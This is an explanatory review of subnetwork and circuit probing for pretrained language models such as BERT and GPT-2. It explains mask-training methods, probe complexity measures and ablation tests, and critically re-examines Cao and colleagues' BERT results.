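# Subnetwork probing and circuit probing of pretrained language models

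## Probes, subnetworks and how a mask over a frozen model is trained

Subnetwork probing and circuit probing are methods for studying what a trained language model has learned and which of its parts are responsible. Both freeze the model's weights and train a mask, a set of zeros and ones that switches parts of the model on or off. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) introduced subnetwork probing, which looks for a part of the model that can perform a linguistic task such as labelling parts of speech. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) introduced circuit probing, which looks for a part that computes an intermediate quantity the model may need for its answer, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural.

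Subnetwork probing and circuit probing both address a problem with an older method, the classifier probe. Researchers train this small classifier on the model's internal vectors, and it is hard to say how much of its success is due to the model. The two newer methods instead train a mask, which can only select among the model's existing weights and so seems to have less room to learn a task by itself.

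### The parts of a transformer

Most models in this field are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the base version of BERT, a 2018 model that learned by filling in missing words, each vector has 768 entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each containing two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much information to take from each of the others, and several units called heads do this in parallel. The feed-forward block, or MLP, works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The numbers in all these matrices are called weights, and they make up most of the values set during training.

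Each of the two blocks adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. Researchers call the running total that passes up the stack the residual stream, and the vector that one block adds to it is the block update. At the top, the model turns the final vector into a prediction.

A neuron is one number in a block's computation, together with the weights attached to it, so it is larger than a single weight and smaller than a block. Lepori and colleagues treat each column of a weight matrix as a neuron, in attention blocks as well as feed-forward blocks, so "neuron" here includes more than the hidden units of the feed-forward block. Some of the older experiments below used LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time. They also produce a vector for each word, and a probe treats those vectors in the same way.

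### Classifier probes and what their accuracy means

To build a classifier probe, a researcher runs a frozen model on a set of sentences and records the vectors at some layer. Each vector has a known label, such as "noun" or "verb". The researcher trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector and tests it on new sentences. If it does well, researchers usually conclude that the model encodes parts of speech. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews this practice and points out that the score depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the model. He gives the example of an accuracy of 87.8 percent, which can't be judged high or low without something to compare it with.

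The classifier may have learned the task from its own training data. If the vectors encode the whole sentence, a large enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from them, even if the model doesn't represent categories such as nouns.

One way to check a probe is to train it on the vectors of a model that has learned nothing. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers on the vectors of several trained LSTMs and of an LSTM with random weights. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags, and supertagging, where each of 1,327 tags describes how a word can combine with its neighbours. With all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the random network was only 3 percentage points behind the best trained one on parts of speech and 8 points behind on supertags. When they cut the classifier's training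 data to 1 percent, the random network fell below every trained one, and even below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag. They suspected that, with enough examples, a classifier can memorize which combinations of words go with which tags, because random weights still mix the neighbouring words into each vector. A further test supported this, as classifiers recovered the identity of neighbouring words better from the random network than from any trained one.

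Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained model and randomized the task instead. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets an arbitrary label, drawn once and then fixed. If "cat" draws tag 17, every occurrence of "cat" counts as 17, whatever the sentence. The model cannot have picked up such a rule from language, so a probe that does well must have memorized the word list. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between the two accuracies:

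$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the linguistic task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe, which is a single matrix followed by a choice among the tags, tagged parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained model built from LSTMs. It reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real tags and 71.2 percent on the arbitrary ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorizing. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units reduced its accuracy on the arbitrary tags to 80.6 percent, while its accuracy on the real ones fell by 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way to limit memorization by switching off random units during training, did not reliably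 raise selectivity. Selectivity measures what a probe can memorize, which is weaker evidence than knowing what it did memorize.

Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents them as the answer to the capacity problem, and *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one for part-of-speech probes. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses similar controls for probes that have no trained classifier. Each probe is a direction, calculated as the difference between the average vectors of two sets of prompts, and the controls randomize both the labels and the directions.

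Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where selectivity, the gap between a probe's scores on real and arbitrary tags, is misleading. A probe that works through prompts scored 74.48 percent on arbitrary tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other results pointed the opposite way. Control tasks rely on the assumption that the model's vectors contain nothing that helps predict arbitrary labels, but those labels depend on the word's identity, which the vectors usually encode.

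### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a number of bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors for a text, only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob as cheaply as possible. A probe helps, because a tag to which it gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. At $p = 0.9$ that is 0.15 bits, compared with 5.5 bits for one of 45 equally likely tags. But Bob needs the probe as well, and sending it costs bits too. The description length is the sum:

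$$L = \text{bits for the probe} + \text{bits for the labels, given the probe}$$

A probe that memorizes saves on the labels and pays for it in its own length.

Voita and Titov computed the description length in two ways. The variational code encodes the probe's weights directly, using fewer bits for a weight whose exact value hardly matters. The online code never sends the weights. Alice sends a small first portion of the tags uncompressed, she and Bob both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next portion. They repeat this until Bob has all the tags. The whole transmission is short if the probe can learn a regularity from a few examples.

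On ELMo's first layer, the probe scored 97.5 percent on real tags and 91.9 percent on arbitrary ones, a modest gap, but the variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the arbitrary ones. On the word-embedding layer, the probe was more accurate on the arbitrary tags, 96.3 percent to 93.7, but the code for the real tags was still shorter, 163 kilobits against 267. The online code was also shorter for the real tags on both layers. Code length also separated trained models from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. In a separate part-of-speech experiment, the probe scored 97.8 percent on a trained first layer and 95.7 percent on a random one, while the variational code for the trained layer was about a quarter shorter, 209 kilobits against 273.

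Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, took the opposite position: always use the most accurate probe, however complex. For them the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a vector $R$ and a property $T$,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

which is the number of bits by which knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the property. A probe's prediction loss can only overestimate the remaining uncertainty $H(T \mid R)$. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view there is no difference between a probe that learned the task and a vector that encodes it.

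The argument is valid, but it also implies that mutual information with the tags is the same for a good model's vectors as for the raw text, as Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues themselves prove. The vectors are computed from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about the tags than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, which is a mild assumption, they contain exactly as much. Researchers want to know how easily that information can be extracted, so the probe's complexity matters again.

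In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) proposed a compromise, which is to train probes at many levels of complexity and plot accuracy against complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. They measure the complexity of linear probes by the rank of the matrix or by its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values), and that of probes in general by how well the probe can fit shuffled labels. They also object to description length as a measure, because it depends on which weights Alice and Bob agree beforehand to treat as likely, and a researcher can choose that agreement to favour a particular probe. Their experiments show why both accuracy and complexity matter. If only the simplest probes count, a code that gives each word its own number beats BERT's vectors at part-of-speech labelling, because that task depends mostly on the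 identity of the word.

A classifier probe is separate from the model, so it cannot show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Measuring the probe's complexity does not solve this problem. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property always had the same value. The property could not help with the task, yet probes could still learn to predict it from the models' vectors. A mask selects parts of the model itself, so a researcher can also try removing them.

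### What a mask does

Write the frozen model as $f(x; w)$, where $x$ is the input and $w$ stands for its $N$ weights. A mask $m$ has an entry of 0 or 1 for each weight, and the subnetwork is

$$f(x;\, m \odot w),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. A weight with a 1 keeps its trained value and a weight with a 0 drops out. Take a neuron with weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 and inputs 1, 2 and 3. Its output is 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.1. Under the mask 1, 0, 1 the output becomes 1.1. No weight has changed value, and the neuron behaves quite differently. Choosing a mask is therefore a kind of training too, and a mask can get useful behaviour even out of random weights.

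*NeuroSurgeon* (Lepori, Pavlick and Serre, 2023), which describes a software library for this kind of analysis, uses "subnetwork" for any subset of a model's weights or neurons and "circuit" for a portion of the model that performs some function. Any mask therefore gives a subnetwork, but calling that subnetwork a circuit requires evidence that it performs some function.

Subnetwork probing adds some new weights, in a small classification head that turns the masked model's vectors into labels. For part-of-speech tagging, the head is one linear layer. Cao and colleagues train the head together with the mask. They compare this method with a classifier probe that has the same kind of head but adds a hidden layer between it and the unmasked model, so the comparison is between the mask and that hidden layer.

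A mask entry need not control a single weight. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, showed that a whole group of weights can share one entry, and that the penalty for keeping the entry can count the size of the group. The size of the unit is the mask's granularity. Cao and colleagues treat BERT's encoder as 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights and vary the granularity between these limits:

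| What one entry switches | Weights per entry | Entries in the mask |
|---|---|---|
| A whole matrix | 589,824 | 72 |
| A quarter of a matrix | 147,456 | 288 |
| A neuron (one column) | 768 | 55,296 |
| A single weight | 1 | 42,467,328 |

They measure the complexity of a mask as one bit per entry, and that of the hidden layer as between 1 and 32 bits per weight. At full size the hidden layer has two matrices of 768 by 768, or about 1.18 million weights, which makes it at least 21 times as complex as a neuron mask. But a mask over single weights takes 42 million bits, more than the roughly 38 million for the hidden layer at 32 bits per weight. Low complexity therefore comes from using a coarse mask, not from masking itself. One bit per entry is also a crude measure, since an efficient code would need only about 0.29 bits per entry for a mask that is 95 percent zeros. The count leaves out the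 head, and it also leaves out the bits needed to encode the labels, which Voita and Titov include.

Despite their drawbacks, fine masks can separate functions that a mask over neurons could not. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) compares neurons to wires. Two functions can pass through the same neurons and still use different weights to compute their results.

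### Replacing the search

Finding the smallest mask that works by trying every one is infeasible, because a mask with $N$ entries has $2^N$ possible settings. Even the coarsest mask in the table has $2^{72}$, or about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$. Testing a billion per second would still take around 150,000 years, and each test requires running the model on a dataset. For masks over single weights, the number of possible settings has nearly 13 million digits.

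Gradient descent avoids such a search when the quantity to adjust varies smoothly, because it can then compute which small change would reduce the error. The goal is easy to write down in that form:

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \; L\big(f(\cdot\,;\, m \odot w)\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i$$

The loss $L$ is the error on the linguistic labels in subnetwork probing, and in circuit probing it measures how poorly a block's outputs group by the hypothesized variable. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda$ for every mask entry that stays on. Without it, the objective would not favor removing weights that the task does not need. Because an entry that jumps between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient, all the methods in use give each entry a real-valued parameter, compute a continuous stand-in for the mask from these parameters, train them with the penalty in place, and convert the result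 to zeros and ones at the end.

The last step matters because an entry left at 0.5 would make a weight of 0.8 act as 0.4, a value it never had in the model. A mask with such entries adjusts the model's weights as well as selecting among them. The three stand-ins below differ mainly in how they handle fractional entries.

#### Hard concrete

Louizos and colleagues devised the hard concrete distribution to shrink networks during ordinary training, and Cao and colleagues applied it to frozen ones. Each entry has a trainable location $\theta$. At every training step the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

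$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \theta\right)\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the draws crowd towards the ends of that range. The value $s$ never reaches 0 or 1 exactly. The method therefore stretches the range to run from $\gamma = -0.1$ to $\zeta = 1.1$ and then cuts off whatever sticks out, so that exact zeros and ones do occur.

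The mask value $z$ is 0 when $1.2s - 0.1 \le 0$, that is, when $s \le 1/12$. The sigmoid equals 1/12 at $-\log 11 \approx -2.40$. If $\theta = 0$ and $\beta = 2/3$, then $\log\frac{u}{1-u}$ must be at most $\frac{2}{3} \times (-2.40) \approx -1.60$, which means $u \le 0.168$. Since $u$ is uniform, $z$ is exactly 0 with probability about 0.17. By symmetry, it is exactly 1 with the same probability, and it falls in between about two thirds of the time. If training raises $\theta$ to 3, $z$ is exactly 1 with probability 0.80 and exactly 0 with probability 0.01.

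The penalty is the probability that the entry is not zero, which has a smooth formula:

$$P(z \neq 0) = \sigma\!\left(\theta - \beta \log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

It is 0.83 in the example with $\theta = 0$. Cao and colleagues average this over all entries and phase it in with a factor $\lambda$, which stays at 0 for the first quarter of training, rises linearly over the next half and then stays fixed. They found that this schedule improved the search.

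After training, Louizos and colleagues drop the noise and use $\min(1, \max(0, 1.2\,\sigma(\theta) - 0.1))$ as the final mask value. This is 0 for $\theta$ below about −2.40, 1 above about 2.40, and a fraction in between. A strict subnetwork needs every mask value to be 0 or 1, so the fractions require one more cut-off.

#### Gumbel-sigmoid with a straight-through gradient

Csordás and colleagues wanted to rule out fractions during training as well. Each entry has a trainable number $l$, and the method draws two random numbers $U_1$ and $U_2$ between 0 and 1 and turns them into a noise term $g$:

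$$g = \log(-\log U_1) - \log(-\log U_2), \qquad s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{l - g}{\tau}\right), \qquad b = \big[\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5} - s\big]_{\text{stop}} + s$$

The noise has the same distribution as in hard concrete, so $s$ is the same kind of random variable, but the next step differs. The symbol $\mathbb{1}_{s>0.5}$ is 1 if $s$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the bracket marked "stop" counts as a constant in the gradient calculation. In the forward pass, the two copies of $s$ cancel, so the weight is multiplied by exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, the gradient flows only through the final $s$. For example, if $l = 2.2$, $U_1 = 0.3$ and $U_2 = 0.6$, then $s$ is 0.79. The network runs with the weight fully on, and the update to $l$ uses the slope of the sigmoid where its output is 0.79.

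That gradient is an approximation, and Louizos and colleagues had listed its bias as a reason to avoid the straight-through approach. Csordás and colleagues reply that the errors do not build up, because the mask acts directly on the weights and each gradient path crosses at most one approximated step.

An entry is on with probability $\sigma(l)$, which does not depend on the temperature $\tau$. They set $\tau$ to 1 and start each entry at a probability of 0.9. They also add the penalty $\alpha \sum_i l_i$, which lowers every $l$ at a constant rate unless the task loss counteracts it. After training, an entry becomes 1 if $\sigma(l) > 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. They found that the probabilities were already close to 0 or 1, so thresholding changed little.

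#### Continuous sparsification

Savarese, Silva and Maire (2019), in *Winning the Lottery with Continuous Sparsification*, removed the randomness. Each entry has a trainable number $s$, and the mask value is

$$m = \sigma(\beta s).$$

Training starts with $\beta = 1$, which gives the sigmoid a gentle slope, and raises $\beta$ exponentially until the sigmoid is almost a step function. The penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \sigma(\beta s_i)$. Savarese and colleagues train the weights and the mask together. In circuit probing, Lepori and colleagues freeze the weights and train only the mask. They start every $s_i$ at 0, so every weight begins at half strength, and raise $\beta$ to 200 over 90 passes through the data.

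Suppose an entry settles early at $s = 0.02$. At $\beta = 1$ the mask value is $\sigma(0.02) = 0.505$, almost midway between 0 and 1. Halfway through the schedule, $\beta$ is about 14 and the value is 0.57. At $\beta = 200$ it is $\sigma(4) = 0.982$. An entry at $s = -0.02$ goes from 0.495 to 0.018. The final mask uses only the sign of $s$, and is 1 if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Entries further from zero also become hard to change late in training, because the sigmoid is almost flat there, for example at $s = 0.1$ and $\beta = 200$. Most of the final mask values are therefore determined early in the schedule.

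Savarese and colleagues argue that random masks make a network's output vary from one pass to the next, and that the mask used after training differs from those used during training. In their pruning experiments, continuous sparsification trained faster than methods with random masks and produced sparser, more accurate networks. The weights in those experiments could adapt to the mask, which is impossible in a frozen model, so the result applies only partly to probing. In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) cite this result as their reason for using continuous sparsification on frozen models.

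Penalty strengths cannot be compared directly across studies. Cao and colleagues average the penalty over the mask and set $\lambda$ to at most 1 in their main evaluation. Circuit probing sums the penalty instead, so $\lambda$ has to shrink as the model grows, from $10^{-6}$ for a one-layer transformer to $10^{-7}$ for GPT-2 Small and $10^{-8}$ for GPT-2 Medium.

### Keeping the subnetwork and removing it

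Researchers test a finished mask in two ways. The first test runs the subnetwork alone, $f(x; m \odot w)$. The second, an ablation, swaps the mask's zeros and ones to run the model without the subnetwork, $f(x; (1-m) \odot w)$.

Both tests are more informative when there is a second task for comparison. Csordás and colleagues train a mask on task A, then test on both A and another task, B. If the subnetwork is specific to A, it should do well on A and badly on B, and the model without it should do the reverse. *Break It Down*, by Lepori and colleagues, uses two simple rules that together make up a harder one as the tasks, and measures the difference in accuracy between them. Accuracy on the target rule minus accuracy on the other rule should be positive for the subnetwork and negative for the ablated model. If the model doesn't handle the two rules separately, both differences should be near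 zero.

Failure in the rest of the model is stronger evidence than the subnetwork's success when it runs alone. Training selects the mask so that the subnetwork performs the task, so its success is partly a result of the search. The training objective does not reward failure in the rest of the model.

Ablation can mislead in two ways, though. If tasks A and B share weights, such as those that read the input, removing A's subnetwork also damages B. Csordás and colleagues therefore warn that inverting a mask is informative only when the weights are entirely separate. If the model has two ways of doing A, the mask may find only one of them, and removing it may do little harm. Csordás and colleagues checked for this redundancy by training pairs of masks on the same task in a small image classifier. On average, 93 percent of the weights kept by either mask were kept by both, so that network had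 little redundancy. Because dropout encourages redundancy, Lepori and colleagues trained the image models in *Break It Down* without it.

Removing a large part of any network may also break it, so in their GPT-2 experiments, Lepori and colleagues compare removing the circuit with removing each of five random sets of neurons. Each set is the same size as the circuit and drawn from outside it. If only removing the circuit does harm, the damage depends on which neurons are removed and not on how many. Those neurons may still compute other things besides the variable in question, since a single neuron often takes part in several computations. The sparsity penalty is there partly to keep neurons irrelevant to the variable out of the circuit.

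## Finding parts of speech, parses and names in BERT

Cao and colleagues tried subnetwork probing on three tasks in BERT-base. They ran each subnetwork alone and never removed one to test the rest of the model, so their results show what a masked BERT can do but don't establish what the full model relies on. They compared the mask with a classifier probe on trained BERT and on random models, varied the size of both probes, and counted the weights that remained in each layer.

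### The tasks and the two probes

In the sentence "Maria visited Paris", part-of-speech tagging labels the words as proper noun, verb and proper noun. Dependency parsing links each word to a parent and labels the relation, marking "Maria" as the subject of "visited" and "Paris" as its object. Named entity recognition identifies "Maria" as a person and "Paris" as a place.

For tagging and parsing, Cao and colleagues trained on 12,541 English examples from Universal Dependencies, a collection of annotated text, and evaluated on 2,002 others. For names, they used data from a 2003 competition, with 13,862 training and 3,235 test examples. The parsing score is a version of the labelled attachment score, the share of words given both the right parent and the right relation to it. The score for names is F1, which combines the share of proposed names that are correct with the share of real names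 found. The model, bert-base-uncased, converts all text to lower case, so none of the methods could use capital letters to spot names.

Both probes end in a trained head, which for tagging and names is a linear layer that chooses among the labels. For parsing it is a biaffine head, which takes the vectors of two words and scores how likely one is to be the other's parent, and in which relation. Below its head, the classifier probe has a hidden layer, which computes

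$$\text{MLP-1}(v) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{LayerNorm}(U V^{\top} v)\big)$$

Here $v$ is the vector that BERT produces for a word, and $U$ and $V$ are trained matrices of size 768 by $r$. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a vector so that its entries have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ReLU replaces negative entries with 0. The number $r$ limits how much information can pass through the layer. Cao and colleagues set it to 768, its maximum, except where they vary complexity. Their default mask has one entry per neuron.

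They trained everything for 30 passes through the data, so the sparsity penalty started after 7.5 passes and reached its maximum strength 15 passes later. That maximum was 1 in the main experiments. At that strength, switching off 1 percent of the mask entries lowers the objective by only about 0.01, because the penalty is an average over all entries. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was 0.2 for the mask and 0.00005 for the heads and the classifier.

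### Results on trained BERT

The table gives all the scores, with fine-tuning (training every weight of BERT) for reference. "Reset encoder" is a BERT with random weights in its 12 layers but trained word embeddings (the initial vectors for each word). In "all reset", the embeddings are random too.

| Task | Model | Neuron mask | Classifier | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Trained BERT | 93.39 | 90.25 | 95.69 |
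| | Reset encoder | 87.53 | 86.53 | 86.47 |
| | All reset | 71.53 | 69.16 | 84.42 |
| Dependency parsing | Trained BERT | 86.86 | 76.65 | 89.93 |
| | Reset encoder | 54.31 | 54.09 | 79.10 |
| | All reset | 39.84 | 42.81 | 74.48 |
| Names | Trained BERT | 87.94 | 84.80 | 93.68 |
| | Reset encoder | 68.09 | 69.35 | 81.80 |
| | All reset | 30.83 | 53.25 | 70.08 |

On trained BERT, the mask scores higher than the classifier on every task, by 3.14 points each on parts of speech and names and by 10.21 points on parsing. It scores within 2.3 points of fine-tuning on parts of speech, 3.1 on parsing and 5.7 on names.

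Part of this lead may arise because the mask can change the computation in all 12 layers, while the classifier sees only the vectors at the top of BERT. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that using the entire model is one source of their probe's strength. BERT's top layer is a poor source of syntactic information. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a review of research on BERT, reports broad agreement that this information is most prominent in the middle layers, and mentions an experiment in which layers 6 to 9 were best for recovering the depth of words in the parse tree. A mask can weaken the late blocks so that more of what the middle layers computed reaches the head. The comparison does not include a classifier trained on a middle layer or a mixture of layers, which would have been a stronger baseline, especially on parsing.

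The learning rate of 0.00005 may also have handicapped the classifier. That rate is typical for fine-tuning BERT, where large steps would damage what the model has learned, but a new classifier has no earlier learning to damage. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, trained a small classifier on BERT's vectors at 0.001, 20 times as high. Cao and colleagues do not report trying other rates. They also give a single number for each case, with no spread over repeated runs, so differences of a point or less are weak evidence.

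Even a better result in a fair comparison on trained BERT would have two possible explanations. The mask may have found a skill that BERT already had, or mask training may have built one out of BERT's weights. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work that used a mask to adapt an image classifier to new tasks, and other work that used masks instead of fine-tuning in language models. The random-model control is meant to distinguish between these explanations.

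### Results on random models

According to the abstract, the subnetwork probe has "lower accuracy on random models" than the classifier and is therefore worse at learning a task on its own. The table contains six comparisons that bear on this, three tasks on two random models each. The mask scores lower in three of them:

| Task | Mask minus classifier, reset encoder | Mask minus classifier, all reset |
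|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | +1.00 | +2.37 |
| Dependency parsing | +0.22 | −2.97 |
| Names | −1.26 | −22.42 |

Only the last difference is large. In the body of the paper, Cao and colleagues narrow the claim to parsing and names, where they describe the mask's accuracy as much lower. This description is hard to defend for parsing, because the mask is slightly ahead of the classifier on one random model and three points behind on the other. For parts of speech, the mask learned more from random weights than the classifier did, and with the reset encoder it scored a point above fine-tuning. Random networks contain capable subnetworks, so a mask can achieve more with them than one might expect.

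The 22-point difference on names also needs careful interpretation, because F1 gives no credit for leaving words outside names unmarked. Most words are not part of a name, so a probe that rarely marks one can label most words correctly and still score close to zero. That seems to happen to the mask as the penalty grows, because its score with everything reset falls from 30.83 to 22.92, 3.41 and finally 2.04. The low score may mean that a mask cannot memorize names, or that training led it to mark few of them.

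Better evidence for the mask is that the gap between its scores on trained BERT and on a random model is wider than the classifier's in all six comparisons. On parsing with the reset encoder, the gap is 32.55 points for the mask and 22.56 for the classifier. On parts of speech with everything reset, the gaps are almost the same, at 21.86 and 21.09. The wider gaps don't show that the mask learns less by itself, because in five of the six cases most or all of the difference comes from the mask's higher score on trained BERT. The exception is names with everything reset, where 22.42 of the extra 25.56 points come from the mask's lower score on the random model. If the classifier's scores on trained BERT are too low for the reasons above, the mask's advantage in these gaps is also less impressive.

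The penalty strength also affects the outcome. In an appendix, Cao and colleagues repeat the experiments at strengths of 5, 25 and 125. At 25, the part-of-speech mask scores 90.66 on trained BERT, slightly above the classifier, and 86.23 and 68.65 on the two random models, slightly below it. The abstract's claim therefore holds for parts of speech at that strength, by margins of half a point or less. It holds for names at a strength of 1, and for parsing at none of the four strengths. These results only weakly support a general claim, because choosing a strength for each task after seeing them would mean selecting the favourable ones.

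At a strength of 125, the mask does worse with trained BERT than with the reset encoder, both on parts of speech (84.86 against 86.10) and on names (50.67 against 57.56). Cao and colleagues conclude that this setting seems to require too much sparsity.

When the encoder is reset, the mask scores less than 6 points lower than on trained BERT for parts of speech, but almost 33 points lower for parsing. Most English words usually take one particular tag, so the tag can often be predicted from the word's identity, which the trained embeddings preserve. Parsing depends on how words combine. A high score for parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that the 12 layers have learned anything about them, whichever probe produces it.

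### Accuracy for a given number of bits

Cao and colleagues then compared the probes at many levels of complexity. They varied the mask's granularity in nine steps, with each entry covering 589,824, 147,456, 18,432, 4,608, 768, 192, 24, 6 or 1 weights. For the classifier, they varied $r$ from 1 to 768, also in nine steps. They counted one bit per mask entry. A classifier weight can take any value, and the number of bits it needs depends on the chosen precision, so they drew two curves for the classifier, one at 1 bit per weight and one at 32.

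In their plots, the mask is more accurate than the classifier at any given number of bits, even when each classifier weight is counted as one bit. They therefore claim that subnetwork probing Pareto-dominates the classifier. For parts of speech and parsing, the mask keeps a high accuracy with only 72 bits, while the classifier's accuracy falls steeply at around 20,000 bits.

The number 72 comes from their description of BERT as 72 matrices of 768 by 768 weights. BERT-base does have 72 matrices in its layers, six in each of the 12, but not all are of that size. Four of the six belong to the attention block and measure 768 by 768. The two in the feed-forward block measure 768 by 3,072, four times as large. The true number of weights in these matrices is

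$$12 \times (4 \times 768^2 + 2 \times 768 \times 3{,}072) = 84{,}934{,}656,$$

exactly twice the 42,467,328 that follows from the description. The larger figure also fits the model's total of 110 million weights, of which the embeddings account for about 24 million.

If the coarsest mask has one entry per matrix, 72 bits is correct, although some entries then control four times as many weights as others. If it has one entry per 768 by 768 square, it has 144 bits. Using the true matrix shapes, a neuron mask has about 83,000 entries if each column of 3,072 weights gets one entry, or about 111,000 if each gets four, rather than 55,296. The full-size classifier, with about 1.18 million weights, is then at least 10 times as complex as the neuron mask, compared with 21 times using the count of 55,296. These corrections would barely move the curves, which Cao and colleagues plot on a logarithmic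 scale.

The way they shrink the classifier has a larger effect. At $r = 1$, the product $V^{\top}v$ is a single number $c$, and the hidden layer computes $c\,u$, where $u$ is the one column of $U$. LayerNorm then removes the size of $c$ and keeps only its sign:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(c\,u) = \pm\,\frac{u - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)}$$

Unless $c$ is very close to zero, every word ends up with one of two vectors, so the head can assign at most two different tags. At $r = 2$, only an angle gets through. The steep fall at 20,000 bits corresponds to an $r$ of about 13, at one bit per weight. So the smallest classifiers do badly because they throw away most of what BERT computed. The smallest mask has no such bottleneck, since the head above it still receives all 768 numbers for each word.

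A fairer comparison for the 72-bit mask would be the head alone, trained on unmasked BERT with no hidden layer, which uses zero bits by this way of counting. The 72-bit mask can always match this baseline by keeping every matrix, so masking may contribute little to its high accuracy. Cao and colleagues do not report the accuracy of the head alone, and without it we cannot tell from the left end of their plot what the mask contributes.

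### The uncounted head

The documentation of NeuroSurgeon, the software library that reimplements subnetwork probing, describes the method as training "a binary mask and a linear probe at the same time". The linear probe is the head, which is itself a classifier probe. Cao and colleagues leave the head out of the count for both methods.

The omission is large. Universal Dependencies distinguishes 17 parts of speech, so a linear head that maps 768 numbers to 17 tags has 13,073 trained values, including one constant per tag. Even at one bit each, these values take about 180 times as many bits as the 72-bit mask. At 32 bits each, they take 418,336 bits, more than seven times the 55,296 bits that Cao and colleagues assign to a neuron mask. A biaffine head can be far larger. If it uses BERT's vectors at full length, one of its matrices alone has 589,824 weights.

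Both probes have the same kind of head, so counting it would add the same amount to each and leave the mask ahead wherever it was before. But the relative differences in complexity would shrink. At one bit per weight, the 1,536 weights in the smallest classifier's hidden layer make it 21 times as complex as the 72-bit mask. Counting the head for parts of speech at the same rate brings the totals to 14,609 bits for the classifier and 13,145 for the mask, a difference of 11 percent.

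The head also limits what a subnetwork's accuracy can show. It learns from labelled examples which direction in BERT's vectors stands for "verb", and the mask adapts to it during training. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the masked BERT can tag words without the head's help, the way BERT predicts missing words by itself. The random models provide a partial check, because the head can learn from them too. With everything reset, the head and mask together reach 71.53 percent on parts of speech, which gives an idea of how much they can do without any pretraining. Later work on string operations avoids this problem by not using a trained head.

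### Where the subnetworks lie

A mask also shows which layers the subnetwork uses. To get small subnetworks, Cao and colleagues used the strongest of the four penalties that kept accuracy within 10 percent of fine-tuning, and measured how much of each layer remained. In trained BERT, the subnetworks were concentrated in certain layers, which were lowest for parts of speech, higher for parsing and highest for names. With the reset encoder, the subnetworks were spread evenly over all 12 layers.

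If mask training were inherently biased toward low or high layers, the bias should also have appeared in the random network, but the spread there was even. The order in trained BERT must therefore be related to what the layers learned.

The comparison between tasks is less reliable. Going by the accuracies in the appendix, the selection rule gives a penalty of 25 for parts of speech and parsing but only 5 for names, because the accuracy of the names mask has already fallen to 72.26 at 25. A weaker penalty leaves more unnecessary weights in place, and these could be anywhere. For the reset encoder, no penalty brings parsing or names within 10 percent of fine-tuning the same random model, and Cao and colleagues do not say which penalty they used there. They also describe the measurement as the sparsity of the attention heads. If they measured only the heads, the layer profile leaves out the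 feed-forward blocks, which hold two thirds of the weights in BERT's layers.

They present the order as confirming *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which used classifier probes to locate tasks in BERT and concluded that its layers follow the same sequence as older language software. In that software, one program tagged the words, the next used the tags to parse the sentence, and others then found names, worked out who did what to whom, and linked expressions such as "Maria" and "she".

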